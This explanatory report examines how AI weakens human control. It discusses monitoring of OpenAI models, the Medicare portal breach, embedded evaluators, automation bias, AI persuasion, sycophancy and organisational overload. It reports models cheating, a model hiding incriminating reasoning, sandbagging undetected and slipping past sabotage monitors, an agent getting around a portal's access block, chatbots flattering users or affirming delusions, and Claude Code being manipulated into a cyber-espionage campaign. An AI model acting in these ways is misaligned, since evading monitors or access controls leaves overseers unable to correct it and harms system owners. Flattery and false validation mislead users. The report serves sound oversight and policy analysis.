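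METR drew a similar conclusion from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was fairly obvious. It found this reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report this misbehaviour, it would probably detect worse tendencies as well. METR said it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In its view, good behaviour is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the monitoring still works, and gathering that evidence requires deep access to the developer's systems. METR's reassurance about Sol is also limited, because catching obvious misbehaviour is only weak evidence that a company could catch subtler misbehaviour.

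### Astra's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can check this text for bad intentions as well as bad actions. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that described this safeguard as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Developers can damage it by penalising a model for incriminating thoughts, because the model may learn to leave them out of the text. METR credited OpenAI with avoiding that kind of training.

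GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast puts the control scores at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary text, so the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

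These results mostly show what Astra can do when OpenAI tells it to evade monitoring, and are much weaker evidence of whether it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

That improvement may well be real, but a fall in flags is hard to interpret when the model has also become harder to monitor. As a hypothetical example, if a monitor caught 90% of one model's misbehaviour and 45% of the next one's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

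OpenAI now monitors everything Astra does with tools, both for outside customers and for its own staff, and says developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. One option is to monitor their actions. Deleting a file or entering a website can leave a record regardless of what the model writes about it, but the record helps only if someone reads it in time.

### The Medicare breach

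In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the block. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

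Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach happened on 18 June US time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
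| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew anything. The evidence was in its records, but the company found it only after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. Without that more visible attack, the evidence might have gone unread for longer.

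OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts". Checking before raising an alarm is sensible, but an earlier warning would have let the portal's owner check too and close the weakness in the meantime. OpenAI then wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

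At the same hearing, on 6 October, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So the government was relying on OpenAI, whose agent had caused the breach, to report it.

The government called the impact minor, but the same delay could do much more harm in other cases. The number of incidents that occur before the first warning is about the incident rate multiplied by the reporting delay, so one incident a week and an 83-day delay would mean about 12. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It said it was spending over US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. Using AI models is probably the only practical way to review that much data, but they may miss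 some of the same things as the agents they are checking.

### Who else could look?

Interpretability research lets researchers examine a model without relying on what the model writes. Anthropic already uses it in safety assessments, including the one for Mythos Preview. But its readings are often ambiguous, and researchers have no simple way to confirm what a model "privately" suspects. For now, it works better alongside tests and logs than as a replacement for them.

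Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within an AI company, could check the company's procedures as well as its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested finished models shortly before release, but serious problems can arise much earlier, when only the developer is using the model. The Medicare breach fits this argument because it involved an internal agent in an internal test.

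In an early trial, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public received only a broad summary of their 61-page report. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

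Both companies have since gone further. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, though it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, under which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI with defined limits on their access, which they may explain publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

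Embedded evaluation is therefore under way, but on terms that the companies have agreed to. The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They will probably leave a lot unread. In the summer trial, two people found important faults in three weeks, but if such a small team found nothing, that would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

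A safety case could make gaps like these easier to spot. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for hazards such as nuclear plants. Writing one makes developers state their assumptions, although it doesn't gather new information. If the argument depends on monitors catching sabotage, for example, a reviewer can ask how often they caught sabotage that the model tried to hide. Safety cases for AI are still mainly voluntary.

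Mandatory incident reporting would give governments information that companies can now choose to withhold. California's Senate Bill 53 already covers loss of control, though a low-impact breach like this one might not qualify. Australia's inquiry first wrote to the prime minister on 12 October, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Its final report in November made 46 recommendations, including evaluators with "employee-like access" and clear reporting deadlines. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) points out that none of the recommendations changes the law by itself.

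The government has also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate official review. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The published review creates no duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). National standards on how companies must notify the government are due by the end of 2026, and the government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

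Much of a reporting rule's effect will depend on when the deadline starts running. A rule that gave companies three days from discovery would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but none of the 54 days before the discovery. Developers have to notice incidents sooner to shorten that earlier period. OpenAI told the inquiry that it has added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). No Australian law yet requires OpenAI to keep that monitoring running.

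## Does relying on AI make people's decisions and goals worse?

Many people now use advice from AI systems to make decisions. That advice can make their decisions better or worse, and it can also change what they want. Chin and colleagues treat failures in decision-making and goal-setting as possible ways of losing control. When making decisions, people can freeze or stick to a rule that no longer fits. They can also take up self-defeating goals, or lose the ability to choose for themselves in one part of life.

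### Following the machine, or its silence

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other evidence. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that checks prescriptions. She makes an error of commission if she dispenses a wrong dose the software suggested, even though the doctor's note points to a different one. If the software fails to flag a dangerous combination of drugs and she misses it because she has stopped looking, that is an error of omission.

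Errors of omission are harder to notice, since there is no bad advice to point to afterwards. Suppose 100 dangerous prescriptions reach a pharmacy each year, and the pharmacist used to catch 80 of them by herself. New software flags 90 of them. If she now looks only at what it flags, she catches 90. If she also checked everything else as carefully as she used to, she would catch about eight of the other ten, assuming the cases the software misses are no harder for her than the rest. So the software has helped her, but relying on it still lets through about eight dangerous prescriptions a year that she could have stopped. If the software flagged only 70 and she relied on it in the same way, she would catch ten fewer than she did alone.

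When the machine gives an answer every time, a short formula describes how well the person and the machine do together:

joint accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

Here *a* is how often the AI is right, *p* is how often the person ends up right when the AI is right, and *q* is how often the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. Suppose *p* is 0.98 and *q* is 0.30, so the person nearly always accepts good advice but corrects bad advice less than a third of the time. The person then ends up right 91% of the time with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and 71% of the time with an AI that is right 60% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time without AI would do better with the first AI and worse with the second.

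If a person working alone is right a share *h* of the time, the AI's break-even accuracy is *a* = (*h* − *q*) / (*p* − *q*). In this example it is about 74%, and a less accurate AI makes the person's decisions worse.

The pair can also do worse than the AI alone if the AI is accurate enough. The person corrects some of the AI's wrong answers but changes some of its right answers to wrong ones, and as the AI improves there are fewer wrong answers to correct. With these numbers, the two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 94% of the time. If it were right 99% of the time, the pair would be right only 97% of the time. The pair therefore beats both the person alone and the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 94%.

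### Experiments on people working with AI

That helps to explain a result that surprised many people in 2024. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. Pairs also tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. Few of the experiments involved chatbots like today's, which explain their answers fluently and will discuss almost anything.

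Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people treat a chatbot's answers, using seven reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five. Some participants worked alone, while others could open a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

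In the first study, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who could use the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

That last figure overstates the harm. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people often give on their own. So many of those who followed it would have made a mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm, which is still considerable.

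The same results give real values for *p* and *q*, 0.71 and 0.315. By the formula, a chatbot that was right half the time would leave people right about 51% of the time, slightly better than they did alone. It would make them worse only if it was right less than about 36% of the time. That threshold is low because people found the puzzles hard, and an expert who is usually right alone has more accuracy to lose.

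AI also has to be more accurate to help people who are trying hard. In a third study, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had got it right. Without the chatbot, this group got 64% right, compared with 42% for the unpaid group. With the chatbot, which was wrong about half the time, the paid group got 63% right overall, so on average they gained nothing from it. The unpaid group gained about seven points. The comparison is rough because each participant answered only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it suggests that mediocre AI mostly helps people who would otherwise not have tried very hard.

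Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first study, average confidence was 65% among people who worked alone and 77% among those who had the chatbot, and it was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers. The added confidence could do more lasting damage to a control loop than the errors themselves, because people who feel sure have less reason to check again.

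Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. Across all three studies, when participants consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 20% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, and people who scored higher on a test of reasoning were less likely to. These results don't show that scrutiny was minimal, because someone who follows a wrong answer may have thought about it and found the explanation convincing. The studies also tested only errors of commission, because the chatbot never failed to mention a problem it should have raised.

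### Persuasion against expert humans

Goals are harder to assess than puzzles because they have no correct answer to check against. Defining control as setting attainable goals and reaching them also leaves a gap, because a voter who has been talked into wanting something else can still do both. But not every change of goal is a loss of control, since control requires people to change their goals when circumstances change. How the change came about seems to matter. A voter who changes her mind because she learned something true is still in control, but one who was persuaded by an invented statistic may be working towards somebody else's goal.

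*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far AI and skilled humans can move people's views. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

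| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift towards the policy, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, coached | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

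The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies they expected to argue best, and the top performers could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it made no statistically clear difference to how persuasive they were. None of the 275 people who argued about policy in the first two studies had an estimated persuasive effect larger than the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

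Speed and length seem to account for most of the AI's lead. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When held to the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable factual claims also tended to persuade more. The full-speed AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12.

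The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. By the paper's figures, the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI, although they made only four or five claims per conversation and the AI made 12. Either some quality of the debaters' arguments made up the difference, or extra claims matter less than the overall pattern suggests.

True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If this holds outside the experiment, people's own judgment gives them very little protection against a persuader who makes false claims.

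The AI also persuaded people to donate money. In the last study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. Both groups had to type, with copying and pasting disabled, so the result doesn't show who would do better face to face.

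Most of the change in attitudes wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

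So one conversation seems unlikely to change what people want for long. A temporary shift could still matter on the day before an election, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Outside a paid study, a campaign would also struggle to get people to read its messages for 14 minutes, though chatbots that people already consult every day don't have that problem.

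### When the AI takes your side

An AI can also affect people's goals by flattering them or agreeing with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including in cases where users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

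One test in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. Reddit's verdicts are not a moral authority, and they probably lean towards American norms, but an adviser who sides with you half the time when everyone else thinks you were wrong is not much use.

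The researchers asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a sycophantic chatbot and half used one the researchers had made less agreeable. The first group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, or 25% higher. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a similar experiment with invented conflicts, these effects were larger, at 62% and 28%, but people probably hold weaker opinions about conflicts they haven't experienced.

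This matters for goals because someone who starts the conversation wanting to save a friendship may end it wanting to be proved right. Cheng and colleagues found a possible reason in the transcripts, where the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

The live experiment has three limitations. It measured what people said they intended to do, and people who intend to apologise often don't. It also compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the less agreeable one making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. Finally, the conflicts were real and the researchers heard only one side, so some participants may have been justified in feeling that they were right.

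The participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. If developers train models on what users like, the models will tend to become more sycophantic.

### What Claude's users do

Experiments can show that an effect exists, but not how common it is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The first two authors work or worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly assessing its own product. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations.

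They counted a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This supplies the criterion that the goal-based definition of control lacks. By this standard, losing a skill or deferring to someone else isn't disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a satellite navigator is no worse off, as long as the navigator works.

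The researchers could rarely tell a person's values from a chat log, so they mostly measured the *potential* for harm. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken an action that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%.

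The rates behind these averages differ widely by subject. The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those on health or society, and below 1% in those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Even low rates can mean many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

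Claude rarely made things up outright. More often, a user offered a suspicion, Claude validated it, and the user built on the answer. In some of these exchanges, Claude responded to stories of secret surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, users asked for exact wording to send to a partner or relative, sent it, and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The true rates could be higher or lower than reported. The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they could see only single conversations and so missed anyone who came to regret something but never told Claude. But rare events are also easy to overcount, as with the face recognition alerts in a crowded station. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one ordinary conversation in 2,000, 750 of the roughly 1,140 cases behind the 0.076% figure would be false. In the researchers' checks,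 over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. That supports the broad patterns, but it is far too coarse a measure to rule out such a small error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise or assuming that they apply to other chatbots.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models, a change in who leaves ratings, and users becoming more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude may each have contributed, but it isn't possible to tell from the data which of them did.

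Users gave above-average approval to conversations with potential for harm and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave well below average approval when they had acted on Claude's advice and gone against their own values, often because they already regretted it. A company can therefore use ratings to find messages that users regret sending, but ratings are close to useless for detecting false beliefs, because the people who hold them are satisfied.

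### Reports of delusions

Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and a few of these cases have ended in serious harm. A case report can show that a person was deluded, that they were using a chatbot and that the chatbot encouraged the belief, but not that the person would have been well without it. Someone who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because it will discuss the same fear at any hour, night after night, in which case the illness explains the heavy use.

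Many such cases will also occur by coincidence. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, according to Sharma and colleagues. If, hypothetically, three in every 10,000 of them developed delusions each year for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, that would be 240,000 people, and some would have a transcript in which the chatbot agreed with them.

The conversations with Claude show a chatbot repeatedly affirming beliefs that a doctor would want to question, but they don't settle whether this does harm. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make harm plausible, since agreement left ordinary people surer of themselves after eight rounds. But feeling surer about a quarrel is very different from psychosis. Researchers can't ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that affirms their delusions, but they could follow large groups of users over time to see whether heavy use comes before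 the first symptoms, or compare relapses among patients who are and aren't offered a more cautious chatbot. Until somebody does this, it seems reasonable to treat the worsening of existing delusions as a credible danger and the creation of new ones in healthy people as unproven.

### Can advice and persuasion improve judgement?

Influence from AI is not harmful in itself. People take advice because they expect it to help them decide better, and in the puzzle experiments it did whenever the chatbot was right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with better statistics can be the best choice available. The live experiment on sycophancy can also be read as an example of helpful influence, since people who talked to the less agreeable chatbot came away more willing to repair a relationship.

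Persuasion can work this way too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and that persuaders who offer a lot of information may leave citizens better informed. They also think AI persuasion should be judged against what it replaces, and much political campaigning is already selective or misleading. Cheap persuasion might help a small charity compete with a rich one.

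AI can also use the same method to talk people *into* conspiracy theories, and listeners in these experiments could barely tell whether it was talking them into one or out of one. If 10% of an AI's claims were false, a listener who heard 37 claims would get about 33 true ones and four false ones, with little idea which were which. Some models in the experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

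Whether AI improves people's judgement therefore depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs it. That is a good reason to reject the claim that AI persuasion is harmful in general, but it does little to resolve concerns about control. If a company's choices about accuracy determine whether its users' beliefs improve, then users benefit only while the company behaves well, and they may have no way of noticing if it stops.

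### Which safeguards work?

One of the better-tested safeguards is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this and other ways of forcing people to think with the usual approach of showing an AI's recommendation next to an explanation. The forcing methods reduced reliance on wrong advice but didn't eliminate it. Participants liked them less, and they worked best for people who enjoy hard thinking. The experiment is older than today's chatbots, but the reason the methods worked probably still applies. Once the pharmacist has written down her own dose, she will notice if the software gives a different one. To guard against errors of omission in the same way, she would have to check every prescription herself first, which would use up much of the time the software was meant to save.

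Rewards and quick feedback also help. In the study where Shaw and Nave paid people and told them how they had done, participants overrode a wrong chatbot 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the unpaid group. They also followed a correct chatbot slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The study combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. Quick feedback would also be hard to provide in jobs where nobody learns for years whether a decision was right, as with many decisions about hiring or social policy.

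People are also less likely to catch an AI's mistakes when they are short of time. When participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle, they caught and corrected the chatbot's mistakes about 6% of the time. If an employer introduces AI and then doubles everyone's caseload, workers will likely do much less of the checking that was supposed to make the AI safe.

Two measures have done less well against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Training human opponents did not make them as persuasive as the AI. Limiting the AI to short, slow messages removed its advantage over the best debaters, but the limited AI still shifted people's views by almost ten points. Such a limit would also slow a chatbot that someone is using to understand a diagnosis.

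The most direct remedy for sycophancy is to build a chatbot that agrees less. The experiments show that researchers can do this, but companies may not, because users prefer the flattering version. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard preference model would favour less disempowering answers. Developers use preference models in training to score possible answers by how much people are expected to like them. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude write up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Training the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers therefore did not also remove the problem, so a developer who wants less of this behaviour will probably have to measure it and train against it.

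## Can AI create more demands than people can handle?

People with accurate information and sound judgement can still lose control if problems arrive faster, or in more forms, than they can deal with. A court that needs a day to establish whether a recording is genuine can check one recording a week, but not a hundred. Chin and colleagues treat this as a shortage of requisite variety, meaning that the court's responses are too few, too weak or too slow for the problems it faces.

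### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the idea as a theorem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described a game in which one player picks a disturbance and the other, the regulator, sees it and picks a response. A table gives the outcome of each pair. The regulator tries to hold the outcomes to as few as possible. Ashby assumed that, under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. In that case

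number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose the weather can push an office's temperature off target by any whole number of degrees from −4 to +4, which makes nine possible disturbances. The thermostat can warm the rooms by three degrees, cool them by three degrees or do nothing. If it always picks the best of these three responses, the temperature ends up one degree too low, exactly right or one degree too high. No set of three responses could leave fewer outcomes. Under each response, only one disturbance leads to a given outcome, so at most three disturbances can share an outcome, and nine disturbances must lead to at least three outcomes.

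If the weather becomes more varied, with 27 disturbances from −13 to +13 degrees, three responses leave at least nine different outcomes, however strong the heating is. A manager who accepts temperatures up to two degrees off target in either direction can tolerate only five of them.

Ashby also wrote the law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

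Here *V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. In base 3, the first example gives 2 − 1 = 1, or three outcomes, and the second gives 3 − 1 = 2, or nine outcomes. When the variety of the disturbances grows, this minimum stays the same only if the variety of the responses grows by the same amount. But a system can have enough responses and still lack the right ones. A thermostat that could warm or cool the rooms by only one degree would also have three responses, but a four-degree push would leave the office three degrees off target.

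Ashby's minimum assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response, which isn't always true. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference article, gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, moving about randomly more or less, yet finds food and escapes poisons in a complex environment. The article concludes that variety can shrink without a matching response. Ashby had allowed for something like this. If up to *k* disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, the minimum number of outcomes falls to disturbances / (*k* × responses), so with *k* = 3 the thermostat's nine disturbances could end in a single outcome. Thick walls can keep an office at the same temperature in different weather, and a council can answer the same complaint from 500 people with one standard letter. The demands AI adds therefore strain an organisation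 only if they need different responses or take more time than it has, so counting them isn't enough.

Ashby wrote that his law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns the ways outcomes can be arranged in a table. Someone has to observe a real court or company to fill in its table, so the law alone can't show that AI is overwhelming anyone. It does show why good intentions and hard work won't be enough if the disturbances have become too varied for the available responses.

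A system's effective variety includes only the responses it will actually use. Chin and colleagues give the example of the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only during business hours. Outside those hours, which made up most of the week, its effective variety was zero, and the French and Italians had to respond when an incident occurred.

### Does a regulator need a model?

A regulator also needs some way of choosing among its responses. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved what this requires, but their theorem is much narrower than the title suggests.

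They measured success by entropy, which is low when the outcomes are concentrated on a few possibilities, so an optimal regulator makes it as low as possible. Suppose that in one state of the system an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Then it could lower the entropy by shifting slightly toward whichever action makes the outcomes more concentrated. But an optimal regulator can't lower the entropy any further, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system.

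Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model, but most people expect more of a model. If doing nothing always worked, the rule "do nothing" would count as one. Conant and Ashby also conceded that other regulators could succeed equally well without being models, but said these would be "unnecessarily complex". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

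In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the good regulator theorem that applies more widely. Whenever an agent keeps things within a desired range, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that the agent updates as it senses more. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they are as much part of the observer's description as of the agent.

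Neither theorem, then, shows that a manager needs a detailed picture of her business. The 1970 paper's assumption of a particular mix of events is more useful for understanding overload. The best rule depends on that mix, and Conant and Ashby noted that if the mix slowly changes, the rule has to change too. For example, an editor may have learned over many years that fluent, well-referenced papers usually deserve a careful reading. Once AI can make any paper fluent and well referenced, she will focus on the wrong papers if she follows that rule, and she has to find a better rule while submissions keep arriving.

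### More disturbances, and faster ones

AI can also multiply disturbances that people already know how to handle. Chin and colleagues cite Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The figure isn't derived from data, but AI probably widens the gap, because it has reduced the effort of writing something plausible far more than the effort of checking whether it is true.

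Ashby's law applies to a large number of similar cases if we treat the whole batch as one disturbance. Suppose a clerk receives ten documents, each of which may be genuine or forged. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible batches. If she has time to check only three documents, her checks can have only 2³ = 8 different results, so she can respond in only eight ways. That leaves at least 1,024 / 8 = 128 possible patterns of right and wrong decisions, which are the 2⁷ patterns for the seven documents she didn't check. She could have judged any one of those seven correctly if she'd had time to check it.

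Speed matters because Ashby's game assumes that the regulator finishes responding before the outcome begins to take shape. His example is a mouse that gets to its hole before the cat's claws strike. If the mouse makes the same choice a second later, it can no longer control the outcome. AI can make attacks faster. Chin and colleagues describe a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group, allegedly backed by a state, manipulated Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code into carrying out much of the operation by itself, at request rates that no human team could reach.

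### When the queue stops clearing

Overload can come on suddenly even when demand grows steadily. Suppose a reviewer can clear ten cases a day on average, but cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of cases she can clear per day and *λ* is the number that arrive.

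| Arrivals per day | Average days per case | Average cases on her desk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |
| 11 | No stable average | Grows by about one a day |

When arrivals rise 19%, from 8 to 9.5 a day, each case takes four times as long from arrival to completion. At eight arrivals a day, the reviewer is idle a fifth of the time. This slack lets her catch up after a bad morning, though a manager might want to cut it as waste. At 11 arrivals a day, she never catches up. After 250 working days, about 250 cases are waiting, so a new case waits about five weeks before she gets to it.

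Few real queues grow like this for long, because people refuse cases, hire help or spend less time on each case. An overloaded office may therefore have no delays, and any damage will be to the quality of its decisions.

### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges (accepts) it.

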